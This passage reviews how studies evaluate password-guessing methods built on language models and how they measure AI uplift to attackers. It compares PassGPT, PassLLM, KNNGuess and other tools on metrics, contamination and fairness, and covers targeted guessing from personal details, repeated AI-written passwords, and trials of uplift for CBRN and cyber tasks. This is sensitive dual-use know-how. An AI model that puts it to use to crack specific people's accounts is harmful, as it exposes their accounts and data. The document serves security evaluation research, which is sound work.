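Most of these studies report the match rate, which counts each distinct test password once. The account success rate counts every account, so it can rank methods differently. Suppose 40 of 100 accounts share one password and the other 60 all have different ones, which makes 61 distinct passwords. With ten guesses, one method finds only the shared password, for a match rate of 1.6%, and opens 40% of the accounts. Another method finds ten of the other passwords, for a match rate of 16.4%, and opens 10% of the accounts.

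An evaluator interested in online trawling attacks needs the account success rate. The match rate better shows how well a method guesses rare passwords after simpler methods have found the common ones. Some collections support only the match rate. The LinkedIn file, for example, has 60.7 million entries and almost as many distinct passwords, so researchers cannot tell how many people used each one.

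### Maximum length

Many models have a fixed maximum password length, and researchers discard longer passwords. A limit of ten characters excludes about 9% of RockYou passwords but more than a third of those from 000webhost. Two studies with the same limit can therefore leave out very different shares of the passwords that are hardest to guess.

Corrias and colleagues trained every model with maximum password lengths of 8, 10 and 12 characters. Average performance fell by 10.46% when the limit rose from 8 to 10, but by only 2.15% when it rose from 10 to 12. They interpret this as diminishing protection from extra length. But only about 10% of the passwords in the eight leaks have 11 or 12 characters, so including them could not change the average much. When the results are separated by length, match rates fall steeply as passwords get longer. FLA matched 73% of passwords with four to seven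 characters, 36% of those with eight to ten and 11.6% of those with 11 or 12. PassGPT did slightly better than FLA in the longest group, matching 12.6%.

None of these results apply to passwords longer than 12 characters, including those created under the 16-character policy that resisted guessing so well in Kelley and colleagues' experiments.

### Guessing budget

Newer tests confirm that the best method depends on the number of guesses. In *PassGPT+*, Hashcat matched slightly more passwords than the new language model at 100,000 guesses, but fewer from a million onwards. Similarly, Corrias and colleagues found that on six of their eight leaks, a probabilistic grammar nearly kept up with FLA at first, then gained more slowly. A researcher who reports results at only one number of guesses can make either method look better, so a fair comparison shows the curves over the full range that matters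 for the attack.

Researchers also need to say whether they count generated or distinct guesses. A billion passwords generated by PassGAN included only 356 million distinct ones, which matched 15.1% of the RockYou test set. Hitaj and Ateniese also ran Hashcat, a conventional tool, with one standard set of rules. It produced almost the same number of distinct guesses, 362 million, but matched about twice as many passwords (31.8%).

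Hitaj and Ateniese nevertheless report that PassGAN passed Hashcat's result when they let it keep guessing. It needed about five billion distinct guesses, 14 times as many as Hashcat made. They argue that comparisons should focus on how many passwords a method can eventually match, since storage is cheap and an attacker can run PassGAN after Hashcat has finished. This is reasonable when the hash is fast and the attacker has plenty of time. But an attacker who stores guesses in advance must still hash each one for every salted account. Against a slow hash, the attacker may never reach the point where PassGAN takes the lead, and the work each guess takes then determines which method is useful.

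### One model, two scores

PassGPT illustrates how much these choices matter together. *PassGPT+* gives its match rate on RockYou as 19.37%, while Corrias and colleagues report 48.85%.

| | Score of 19.37% | Score of 48.85% |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 100 million | 500 million |
| Longest password | 10 characters | 12 characters |
| Overlap removed from | test set | training data |

The larger budget explains part of the difference. In the first protocol, PassGPT rose from 4.25% at ten million guesses to 19.37% at 100 million. If it kept gaining at the same rate per tenfold increase, it would reach about 30% at 500 million. The higher length limit should have lowered the second score, since longer passwords are harder to guess. That leaves roughly 19 percentage points of the difference unexplained, and the most likely cause is the treatment of overlap. The MAYA rule keeps popular passwords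 in the test set, and these are relatively easy to guess. This is only an estimate, because nobody has changed the three conditions one at a time.

No fixed factor converts scores from one protocol to the other. Hitaj and Ateniese's results suggest that PassGAN would match about 12.6% at 500 million guesses, and Corrias and colleagues measured 12.4%. But FLA's score almost doubled, from 33% with 747 million guesses in Hitaj and Ateniese's test to 60% with 500 million under the MAYA protocol. Hitaj and Ateniese used a smaller version of FLA, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

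The two PassGPT scores therefore can't show whether the model improved. Each is useful only for comparison with the scores of other methods in the same test. Even scores in a single table may not come from the same test. The PassGAN figures in *PassGPT+* match, after rounding, those that Hitaj and Ateniese published, although the two studies used different test sets. The PassGPT figures also appear to come from the earlier PassGPT publication. Copying published scores saves a lot of computing, but some of the apparent gain may then come from the change of test set.

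### Choosing and tuning the baselines

A new method looks better when it is compared with weak ones. *PagPassGPT* (2024) describes its comparison models as the "most recent and relevant work", but FLA's success shows that a recent model can be easier to beat than an old one, even in a field that moves quickly. The gap between methods also depends on the amount of training data. When both were trained on a million RockYou passwords, FLA led PassGPT by 56% to 31%. With the full training set, PassGPT improved to 49%, while FLA gained only about four points.

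Older tools remained competitive in parts of the MAYA tests. On the two smallest collections, from the dating site Ashley Madison and the Italian email service Libero, Hashcat beat every model except FLA. On the two hardest, LinkedIn and 000webhost, the probabilistic grammar was only a few percentage points behind FLA.

Hashcat did worse on the larger collections, partly because of how Corrias and colleagues limited its guesses. It applied all its rules to one word before moving to the next, and they kept only the first guesses it produced. If a set has 50,000 rules (an invented number), 500 million guesses cover 10,000 words, however long the word list is. An attacker could use fewer rules and cover more of the list. For John the Ripper, they drew guesses at random from its full output, and with a longer word list, good guesses made up a smaller share of the draw. They acknowledge both effects.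 Their conclusion that traditional tools have probably reached their performance ceiling is therefore weaker than the results suggest, because they did not test either tool with the best use of its limited guesses.

A 2015 study by Ur and colleagues found that automatic tools, run with the default settings researchers commonly used, underestimated how easily professionals could guess the passwords. Careful configuration improved the tools considerably, and a combination of several well-configured methods came close to the professionals' results. The combination gives each password the lowest guess number that any of the methods gives it. Conclusions about large sets of passwords were often the same whichever well-configured method the researchers used, but the methods differed systematically on individual passwords, such as those with character substitutions.

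The choice of training data is part of tuning a guessing method. Kelley and colleagues first trained a probabilistic grammar on public lists, then added a large commercial word list and some of the passwords from their own study. The additions raised the number of passwords guessed by 96% on average against the three strictest policies, but made little difference against the weaker ones. At a billion guesses, adding the commercial list alone reduced success against several of the weaker policies, perhaps because it made dictionary words look more common as passwords than they are. If a language model is trained on passwords from the service under attack and the baseline only on an old public list, the comparison measures the value of the data as well as the model.

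A combination of methods should be compared with alternatives that have the same total budget of guesses. Hitaj and Ateniese added PassGAN's output to Hashcat's and raised the match rate from 31.8% to 48%. But PassGAN contributed about 20 times as many guesses as Hashcat, and the experiment does not show what another conventional method would have found with that many extra guesses. Corrias and colleagues also pooled the full output of several models. Adding PassGPT to FLA helped more than adding the other four models together, but the pair also had up to twice FLA's budget. On 000webhost and the Russian service Mail.ru, all six models together gained only about one percentage point over FLA alone.

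To find out whether a language model helps a capable attacker, an evaluator should compare the best mix of tuned conventional methods with the best mix that also includes the model, giving both the same total budget.

### Passwords from another population

A split within one leak gives every method training passwords from the same users as the test. Attackers often have to work with data from a different service or country. Corrias and colleagues tested this by training models on one leak and attacking another. FLA's results for three languages show the cost:

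| Trained on | Tested on RockYou (English) | Tested on Mail.ru (Russian) | Tested on Taobao (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockYou | 60.47% | 30.10% | 18.71% |
| Mail.ru | 26.98% | 54.95% | 16.36% |
| Taobao | 23.77% | 20.94% | 45.53% |

On average, such changes of language and culture reduced FLA's performance by 59% and PassGPT's by 66%. PassFlow's fell by only 15%, although it was lower to begin with. After training on Taobao passwords, PassFlow matched 19.6% of the RockYou test set and PassGPT matched 13.3%, though PassGPT usually matched more. FLA still had the highest average performance.

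Differences between services also matter when the users speak the same language. FLA matched 36% of LinkedIn passwords after training on LinkedIn and almost 32% after training on RockYou. On 000webhost, training on RockYou instead of 000webhost cut the match rate from 32% to 17%. A single transfer test cannot show that a model works well on new populations, because the size of the drop depends on which two populations the researchers chose.

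### Sampling error and contamination

Chance in the selection of test passwords has almost no effect on these results. *PassGPT+* reports a match rate of 22.53% on 2,381,822 test passwords. If they are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.2253 × 0.7747 / 2,381,822) ≈ 0.00027

or about 0.03 percentage points. The reported lead over PassGPT is 3.16 points, more than a hundred times larger. But this calculation covers only the draw of test passwords. It leaves out variation between training runs, which nobody can estimate from the single run in *PassGPT+*, and it cannot correct for a different test set or a badly tuned baseline. A bigger sample would make the score more precise without making the comparison any fairer.

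Tests of general language models face another threat to validity, called contamination, because the test data may already be in the model's training data. If a model has learned only from a known list of passwords, the evaluator can remove the overlap. A general model has also learned from enormous amounts of web text, which may include leaked passwords because anyone can download the RockYou file from public sites. *PassGPT+* starts from GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text, and reports no check for leaked passwords in that text. Outsiders cannot make such a check on most commercial chat models because they have no access to the training text.

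Contamination makes it hard to tell whether a model inferred a password or recalled it. In an invented example, a model matches 30% of a famous leak and a conventional program matches 25%. If ten of the model's 30 percentage points come from passwords it memorised from the same leak, it would match only 20% without them, less than the program. The memorised passwords add little to an attacker's abilities, because the attacker can download the leak too. But a match does not prove that the model recalled the password from the leak, because strings like 123456 are common in ordinary text and a model might produce others from general patterns.

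One partial remedy is to give the conventional methods all the major public leaks as word lists, then score the test passwords that appear in those leaks separately from those that don't. Looking up the first group in a list is as effective as recalling them. Success on the second group is better evidence that a model inferred the passwords rather than recalled them, provided that the evaluator's collection of leaks is reasonably complete.

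If a leak became public after the model's training ended, the file itself cannot have been in the training text, but individual passwords from it may have been, because people keep old passwords for years and new users choose the same popular ones. Removing every previously leaked password from the test set would prevent most of the possible recall, but it would also make the test harder than a real attack. Publication dates can mislead, since a recent compilation may consist largely of older leaks. If the stolen file contained hashes, the test set includes only the passwords that somebody managed to crack. Later models may also be trained on the leak, so it may not be new to them.

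Purpose-made passwords avoid several of these problems. Kelley and colleagues, for example, knew the policy behind each of their 12,000 passwords and could describe the people who created them. But the passwords did not protect valuable accounts, and about a third of the participants studied or worked in computing or a related field. Participants who imagined replacing the password of a hacked email account also chose stronger passwords than those who needed one for a survey. The researchers then surveyed users of their university's email system, which had the strictest of the tested policies. Of these users, 59% reported writing down their password, compared with 52% of the participants under the same policy and at most 37% under the others. This suggests that participants behaved somewhat like real users, but it does not show that their passwords were equally easy to guess.

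Such collections are also small. With 1,000 passwords per policy and a match rate of 22.5%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, nearly 50 times that of the large RockYou test. A test this size can detect a big difference between methods but may miss a small one. The passwords also stay uncontaminated only while nobody publishes them or trains a model on them. A canary string, which is a unique marker in the file, can help reveal whether that has happened.

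## What experiments with language models have found

In several published comparisons, language models trained on leaked passwords guessed more passwords than older methods did. The reported gains range from a few percent to more than 100%, but many are smaller when expressed in percentage points or compared with a stronger method. General models with no password training did badly in the one test described here, but that test had serious flaws.

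### From PassGAN to PassGPT

PassGAN showed in 2017 that a neural network could learn to produce plausible passwords from leaked passwords, without hand-written rules. It repeated many of its guesses and gave no probabilities for them, so an attacker could not try the most likely ones first. PassGPT, from 2023, generates a password one character at a time and calculates a probability for each character, which also makes it possible to restrict the output to passwords of a chosen form.

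*PassGPT* (Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj, 2023) reports that its model guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as methods based on generative adversarial networks, the type of system PassGAN uses. *PassGPT+* describes the advantage over PassGAN as roughly 20%, but its own results fit the claim in *PassGPT* better. At 100 million guesses, its match rates are 19.37% for PassGPT, 9.51% for an improved version of PassGAN and 6.73% for the original PassGAN.

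### PassLLM and the size of its gains

Zou and colleagues built PassLLM by adapting general language models, and it works with several families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They tested it on 11 collections of real passwords and compared it with the strongest existing method in each of four situations.

When the attacker had personal details about each user, PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of common users within 100 guesses. An attacker may be able to make that many guesses online, since they stay within NIST's limit. Zou and colleagues report that PassLLM outperformed its best rival in this setting by 15.10% to 45.98%. These percentages must be relative, though the abstract does not say so, because a method that succeeds on at most 31.63% of users cannot lead by 45.98 percentage points.

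An absolute gain is the difference between two success rates, and a relative gain divides that difference by the older method's rate:

absolute gain = new rate − old rate

relative gain = (new rate − old rate) / old rate

If an older method guesses 20% of passwords and a new one guesses 25%, the absolute gain is five percentage points and the relative gain is 25%. A relative gain can look impressive when both rates are low. An improvement from 0.1% to 0.2% is a relative gain of 100%, but it means only one more password guessed in a thousand.

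Dividing PassLLM's success rate by one plus its relative gain gives the rival's rate. If PassLLM's highest success rate came with its largest gain, the rival's rate was 21.7% (31.63% / 1.4598), and the absolute gain was about ten percentage points. If its lowest success rate came with its smallest gain, the absolute gain was 1.6 points. The actual gains must lie between these limits if the two published ranges describe the same tests.

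The table treats the gains in all four situations as relative and calculates how much of PassLLM's success the best rival already achieved.

| What the attacker knows | PassLLM's gain over the best rival | Rival's success as a share of PassLLM's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 2.87% to 17.07% | 85% to 97% |
| Personal details | 15.10% to 45.98% | 69% to 87% |
| Another password of the same person | 6.31% to 13.87% | 88% to 94% |
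| Personal details and another password | 13.44% to 36.14% | 73% to 88% |

Even where PassLLM gained most, an older method with the same personal details achieved more than two-thirds of its success.

Existing tools can turn a person's name, age and hobbies into a word list for an ordinary guessing program. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that a language model could instead learn directly which passwords are likely for someone with those details. It also predicts that models will collect the details, for example from social media. PassLLM's larger gains with personal details support the argument but do not test the prediction, because the researchers supplied the personal information.

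Zou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate the full one. The smaller model produced trawling guesses 11.5 times faster without a significant loss of success. Their public release, *Artifact for our paper*, includes code and two trained models, so other researchers can repeat some of the main experiments.

### Guessing from another password

Li and Wang studied a targeted attack in which one of a user's passwords has leaked and the attacker tries to guess another. Their method, KNNGuess, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, trained only on pairs of passwords that belonged to the same person. PassLLM, which Wang also helped develop, instead adapts a general language model.

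Earlier methods of this kind mainly learned small edits, such as changing capitalisation or shortening a number at the end. They tended to miss larger changes that keep the same idea, such as replacing one animal's name with another and keeping some of the digits. KNNGuess stores examples of how users in the training data changed their passwords. As it builds a guess, it finds the stored examples most similar to the current case (the "nearest neighbours") and combines them with the network's prediction of the next character. It then mixes in popular passwords, since some users choose one of those instead of changing an old password.

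The researchers built 13 attacks from their 12 datasets and compared KNNGuess with five earlier targeted methods. When they excluded users who had reused the leaked password exactly, KNNGuess guessed 25.40% of common users' passwords within 100 guesses. The best earlier method, Pass2Edit, guessed 23.46%. For users the researchers considered more careful about security, mostly those of the web-hosting service 000webhost, the figures were 10.26% and 9.67%.

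The lead over Pass2Edit among common users was thus 1.9 percentage points. The same result gives very different relative gains, depending on the comparison:

| Comparison for common users at 100 guesses | Relative gain |
|---|---|
| Average of the gains over all five rivals | 40% |
| Over the average success rate of the two strongest rivals | 11.45% |
| Over the strongest rival | 8.27% |
| Over the two strongest, with exact reuse included | 4.04% |

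The last gain is smaller because every method starts by trying the leaked password unchanged, which opens the same accounts for all of them. With exact reuse included, KNNGuess succeeded on 47.10% of common users.

The nearest-neighbour search contributed a large part of KNNGuess's performance. At 1,000 guesses, KNNGuess was on average 33.94% more successful than the underlying network alone. Without the popular passwords, it would have lost about a tenth of its success, so a conventional baseline that lacks a good list of popular passwords would make any new method look better.

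Li and Wang chose some of KNNGuess's settings by testing them on one of the 13 attacks, but ran the rival methods with the settings from the original papers. On that attack, the KNNGuess settings they tried gave success rates between 42.39% and 43.82% at 1,000 guesses. This 1.4-percentage-point range is not negligible compared with KNNGuess's small lead over Pass2Edit. However, they tuned on only one attack, and KNNGuess did best in most of the others too.

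PassLLM is not among the five methods in this comparison. Its relative gains in attacks that start from another password are similar in size to KNNGuess's gains over its strongest rivals, but the datasets and baselines may differ. The published gains therefore don't show which method is better, or whether a large general model improves on a smaller network with a store of good examples.

### Does knowledge of ordinary language help?

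*PassGPT+* tests whether GPT-2's knowledge of ordinary language helps it learn passwords from RockYou. The earlier PassGPT had the same type of architecture but started from random weights. The table shows the share of 2.38 million distinct test passwords that each method matched.

| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
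| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Hashcat's lead at 100,000 guesses is about 170 passwords. The relative gain of PassGPT+ over PassGPT fell from 56% at a million guesses to 16% at 100 million, while the absolute gain rose from 0.28 to 3.16 percentage points. Anyone describing how the advantage changes with more guesses therefore has to specify which gain they mean.

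The experiment does not show whether knowledge of language caused the improvement. PassGPT+ has 12 layers instead of eight and went through the training passwords three times instead of once, which might explain some or all of the gain. Its developers also changed how the model represents characters and how it begins each password. They acknowledge that they did not measure the separate effects of starting from GPT-2, adding layers and training for longer. To isolate the effect of starting from GPT-2, they could have trained two copies of the larger model in the same way, one starting from GPT-2 and the other from random values.

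There is also no Hashcat result at 100 million guesses, the number used for the headline figure. The researchers sampled passwords from Hashcat's output, which could have delayed or omitted its most useful guesses. The comparison also leaves out FLA, which beat PassGPT in the MAYA tests. PassGPT+'s lead of about three points over PassGPT is therefore weak evidence that it is the best available method.

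*PassGPT+* includes a second test on passwords from a word list published in 2020. The researchers removed every password that appeared in RockYou, then drew a sample about the same size as the first test set. The model matched 17.72% of these passwords at 100 million guesses, which is 79% of its success rate on RockYou. It had never trained on the newer list, so it must have learned patterns that also occur outside the RockYou leak. But the paper does not report how other guessing methods performed on this list, and any good method might have transferred equally well. The list's publication date also does not show when people chose the passwords.

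The same study also tested a diffusion model, which starts with every character hidden and reveals them over many steps. With ten million guesses, it matched only 0.03% of the RockYou test set. The researchers suspect that errors build up over the steps, and a single wrong character makes a guess useless. However, this model had about 5 million parameters and no earlier language training, while PassGPT+ had 117 million parameters and the benefit of GPT-2's training. The researchers acknowledge that another configuration might reduce the gap.

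*KAPG* adds outside knowledge without a large language model. Its main component is a Markov model that predicts each character from the previous four. A second component searches a collection of popular words, names and cultural references for beginnings similar to the current one. The program combines the two predictions:

combined probability = (1 − λ) × probability learned from passwords + λ × probability learned from outside words

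The weight λ rises when the search finds a close match. In the paper's example, based on the password data, the probability that the next letter after "cov" is "a" is 35%, and the probability that it is "i" is 5%. Once the program finds "covid19" among the outside words, the probability of "i" rises to 35% and that of "a" falls to 20%. A program trained before the pandemic could pick up the new word this way without retraining.

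The researchers tested the method on six Chinese and six English password leaks. They report average relative gains over three rival methods of 36.5% when the training and test passwords came from the same site and 74.7% when they came from different sites. Most of the gain is over the two weaker rivals. With 1.8 million training passwords, *KAPG* beat the strongest of the three, a newer probabilistic grammar, by only 1.3% within a site and 4.1% across sites. It only matched FLA and RFGuess, another machine-learning method, though it trained in about a minute while FLA needed more than 28 hours. All these figures depend on estimates at 10^25 guesses, far more than any realistic attack could make.

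The outside words helped more when there was less password data. Within one site, the advantage over a standard probabilistic grammar was 113.5% with 180,000 training passwords and 50.6% with ten times as many. If language models follow the same pattern, their general knowledge will help most when an attacker has few relevant passwords to learn from. *PassGPT+* does not test this, because its model learned from 9.5 million RockYou passwords.

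### Changing a model's instructions

A language model's output depends on its prompt, the text it receives as instructions. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to get a model's best performance before scoring it. A test with too little elicitation can underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, investigated how much the prompt matters for PassLLM. They used its trawling version, built on a small model with half a billion parameters. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, and a search program kept versions that led to more correct guesses and used them to produce the next ones. The original prompt gave a success rate of 2.02% on RockYou test passwords. The researchers ran the search three times for 100 rounds each, with different models as the writer:

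| Models that wrote the prompts | Average success | Best success |
|---|---|---|
| One small model on the researchers' own hardware | 4.13% | 8.28% |
| One compact cloud model | 3.79% | 7.58% |
| Two cloud models | 6.89% | 8.48% |

The improvement from 2.02% to 8.48% is a gain of 6.5 percentage points, or 320% in relative terms. But the researchers selected the prompts by their success on the test set and reported the best results on that same set, so the best score overstates the likely success on new passwords, even though PassLLM had not trained on the test passwords.

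Luck in selecting the prompt probably explains only a small part of the improvement. If the test set contained just 1,000 passwords (an invented number) and every prompt had a true success rate of 2%, the standard error would be about 0.44 percentage points. The best of 100 prompts would then typically score around 3% by chance, far below 8.48%. A more likely problem is that the search found prompts suited specifically to RockYou. The researchers could have checked this by choosing a prompt on one set of passwords and testing it once on another, preferably from a different service. An attacker would also need known passwords to guide the search, and those passwords might not resemble the target's.

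Mazin and colleagues' result may be compatible with Zou and colleagues' report that the content of the prompt had minimal impact, although Mazin and colleagues present the two as contradictory. They suspect that the earlier study compared only hand-written prompts with a similar level of detail, which would not reveal what a much broader search could find. The prompt's effect may also depend on whether it is changed before or after the model is trained on passwords. A model trained with one prompt might do badly when given another, even if training with the second prompt from the start would have worked equally well.

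Prompts clearly made a difference in the new experiment, since some versions reduced success to zero in two of the three searches. It is less clear that the best prompt makes PassLLM more useful to an attacker. The 2.02% baseline may be low because the original prompt did not suit this setup, in which case the search mostly corrected a poor starting prompt. The researchers also did not run Hashcat, FLA or a probabilistic grammar with the same number of guesses, so the result measures improvement over PassLLM's original prompt but not over conventional methods.

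As further evidence of improvement, Mazin and colleagues compared how often each character appears in the guesses and in real passwords. Their summary measure of agreement rose by 26%. This is weak evidence because the measure ignores character order. Shuffling the characters within every guess would leave the score unchanged, even though it would ruin nearly all the guesses.

The small local model found a prompt almost as good as the best one from the two cloud models, scoring 8.28% against 8.48%. Each search ran only once, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence about which model writes better prompts. The result suggests that an attacker would not need the strongest commercial models for this kind of search.

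### General models without password training

*When Intelligence Fails* tests whether ordinary language models can guess passwords from personal details with no further training. The researchers used software to invent 20,000 profiles, each with a name, username, birth date, location, hobbies, favourite word and email address. They gave each profile to three small models and asked for ten likely passwords. The best model, TinyLlama, succeeded on 1.34% of profiles (268). Falcon-RW-1B reached 0.64% and Flan-T5-Small 0.57%, while a probabilistic grammar reached 31.1%.

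Before comparing passwords, the researchers converted them to lowercase and removed everything except letters and digits. Some of the guesses counted as successes for TinyLlama might therefore have had the wrong capital letters or symbols and failed to open an account. The researchers also compared hashes and found no matches for any of the three models. Hashes match when a guess is exactly right, so the models apparently guessed no password exactly in 20,000 profiles.

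The paper does not explain how the researchers created the passwords, which makes these results less conclusive than they look. If the researchers used a simple rule, such as a name followed by a birth year, a guessing program with the same rule had an unfair advantage. A language model might be better at predicting the passwords people really choose and still fail this test. The grammar's success suggests that the invented passwords were unusually regular. It guessed 31.1% of them in ten attempts, while PassLLM, given real users' personal details, guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of them within 100 attempts. Differences between the two tests could explain part of this gap, but ten guesses rarely find so many passwords without a leaked password to start from.

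The models also represented the technology poorly. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots, and the researchers tried only one form of prompt. Flan-T5-Small scored the same 0.57% with one, five or ten guesses. It may have failed to follow the instructions, either by repeating itself or by not producing a usable list, and a more capable model or a better prompt might avoid that.

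Size alone does not account for the poor scores. The version of PassLLM that Mazin and colleagues used has less than half as many parameters as TinyLlama, and PassGPT+ has about a tenth as many. Both were trained on millions of real passwords. *When Intelligence Fails* also names the lack of such training as a likely reason for the poor scores, and recommends testing it.

The paper contradicts itself on several results:

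| Subject | One part of the paper | Another part |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based method, ten guesses | 21.9% | 33.07% |
| Best language model, ten guesses | TinyLlama, 1.34% | Flan-T5-Small, 0.57% |
| Conventional methods tested | include a Markov model and a probabilistic grammar | include guesses from usernames and email addresses |

The language models are far behind in every version, so the errors do not change the ranking, but they do make the size of the gap unreliable. At most, the study shows that three small general models performed badly with one prompt on one set of artificial passwords. It cannot establish that language models in general do not help attackers, particularly since PassLLM's results with real users suggest that they can.

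None of these experiments used a leading 2026 model to generate guesses. Mazin and colleagues came closest, but their cloud models only wrote prompts for a much smaller model that made the guesses. Other tests may exist, including private ones by the companies that develop the models. Without such results to compare against, the gains of specially trained models and the failures of small general ones can't show how well a current chatbot guesses passwords.

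### Passwords written by language models

Language models can also affect password security by writing passwords for people to use. *KAPG*, for example, presents a password-strength meter that uses a language model to suggest stronger alternatives. A suggested password may look random but still be predictable, because the model is more likely to produce some strings than others.

Help Net Security's *Social data puts user passwords at risk in unexpected ways* describes a test in which researchers had language models write 25,000 strong passwords for 100 volunteers, based partly on each person's characteristics. The targeted guessing model PassBERT guessed only 22 of the passwords, or about one in 1,100. According to the researchers, the combination of personal content and complex structure did not match common guessing patterns.

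PassBERT tests whether passwords written by a language model resemble those that people choose. An attacker who suspects that a language model wrote a password could instead ask the same model for passwords many times and try the most frequent answers first. How well this works depends on how often the model repeats a password, which PassBERT's result does not measure.

If passwords were random, repeats would practically never occur in a small test. There are about 6 × 10^15 possible eight-character passwords if each character can be any of 94 letters, digits and symbols, so the chance of any repeat among 50 random passwords is about one in five trillion.

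Irregular, a security company, reportedly found 18 repeats in 50 passwords from a language model in a February 2026 test. The figure is unconfirmed and could mean two things. If the same password appeared 18 times, an attacker who guessed it would succeed against an estimated 36% of passwords obtained from that model in the same way. By comparison, the most common password at Yahoo belonged to 1.08% of users. If instead 18 outputs duplicated an earlier one, the sample contained 32 different passwords. The most common could then have appeared between 2 and 19 times, and one guess would succeed against about 4% to 38% of passwords.

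Even under the first meaning, 50 outputs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 36% runs from about 24% to 50%. GitGuardian, another security company, reportedly collected 8,000 samples, which would narrow the interval to about one percentage point either way if they all came from the same model and the same request. If they came from many models, the estimate for each would be less precise.

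The 36% would apply only to people who used the same model, made a similar request and kept the password unchanged. If these people owned 1% of a service's accounts (an invented share), trying the password the model generates most often on every account would open 0.36% of them. That is a third of the share of Yahoo accounts that Yahoo's most common password would have opened. An account is in much greater danger if the attacker knows that its owner took the password from that model.

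## Uplift and how studies measure it

The experiments described so far compare guessing programs with one another. Uplift concerns people: it is the difference between what they achieve with a model and what similar people achieve with all the same resources except the model. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it,

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

relative uplift = p₁ / p₀

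A rise from 5% to 10% is an absolute uplift of five percentage points and a relative uplift of 2 (a relative gain of 100%). A model that misleads its users can have a negative absolute uplift and a relative uplift below 1. Relative uplift and relative gain can both look impressive when the two rates being compared are low.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It defines uplift as how much more a non-expert can do with the model than with public tools alone. Most of the trials discussed here concern biology or computer security in general. None tests password guessing, but the same methods apply.

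### Uplift, capability and method gain

Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone needs its help. Gupta and colleagues had specialists rate the instruction a model gave to people planning imaginary attacks. In the chemical domain, the specialists rated 69% of it as equal to an expert's or better. But the researchers found no material uplift in that domain when they compared these people's plans with the plans of people who had only a search engine.

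Method gain is the difference in performance between two guessing methods with the same budget, such as PassLLM's lead over the best competing method. Measuring it requires no human participants because it compares programs.

Companies also use "uplift" for an improvement over an older model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a "7.5% performance uplift" over Nova 1.0 Pro on 40 security challenges. If the figure is in percentage points, the newer model solved three more challenges. The comparison doesn't measure how much the model helps an attacker, because it has no group of people working without a model. Elsewhere the same report uses "uplift" for help to people, so the two senses are easy to confuse.

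Uplift can be large even when method gain is zero. Suppose that novices in a training exercise are given a file of password hashes, which they do not recognise. A chatbot explains what the file is and that a free, standard program exists for such files. If 5% of novices complete the exercise with a search engine and 30% with the chatbot, the uplift is 25 percentage points. The method gain is zero because the same existing program makes all the guesses in both groups.

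The second case is an expert whose well-tuned mix of conventional tools opens 40% of the test accounts. She replaces one of the tools with a guesser built on a language model. On its own, the new guesser beats the old one by three percentage points, which is the method gain, but her other tools were already finding most of the extra passwords. With the same total budget, she now opens 40.5% of the accounts, so the uplift is half a percentage point.

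### How a controlled trial works

Studies should assign participants at random to work with or without the model, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced groups became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. If the teams chose whether to use AI, those that did may have been more skilled or ambitious to begin with, and the comparison cannot separate that difference from the effect of the AI.

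Participants should resemble the attackers the evaluator worries about. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts in all four domains because experts can manage without a model's guidance. In every domain except the nuclear one, they also excluded complete beginners as unable to act on that guidance. For chemistry and biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The researchers argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect. In a randomised trial the opposite seems more likely, since experts would succeed in both groups and dilute the difference.

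Recruiting participants takes a lot of work, even with clear criteria. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people; over 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ten participants, says a truly representative sample is probably impossible to obtain. It recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow, so that researchers can at least see whom their results describe.

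Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave all 153 participants access to the web, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and let about half of them also use leading language models. They blocked the models for the rest, the control group, on both the laptops and the network. They also blocked email and messaging and made discussion forums read-only, so that nobody could get help from another person. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants still reported occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

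Such leaks are hard to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting this type of evaluation, warns that search engines now include AI features and that control participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Participants who know each other may also share what they learned. These leaks make the groups more alike, so the study measures less uplift than the model provides.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a study of people repairing vulnerable software, in which each participant works on two tasks alone and two with a language model. Comparing each person's results with and without the model removes much of the variation in skill, so a study needs fewer participants. But participants get better with practice, and some tasks are harder than others, so the researchers have some participants attempt each task with the model and others attempt it without.

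*Endpoints and time limits.* An endpoint is the result researchers compare between the groups, and they should choose the main one before they see any data. Otherwise they can pick whichever result looks most impressive. The time limit is part of the endpoint. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, a participant who submits nothing within 30 minutes has timed out, whereas Hong and colleagues gave people 39 sessions of four hours each. A model that only saves time can appear to turn failure into success under a short limit, while a long limit may hide the time saved if both groups eventually finish.

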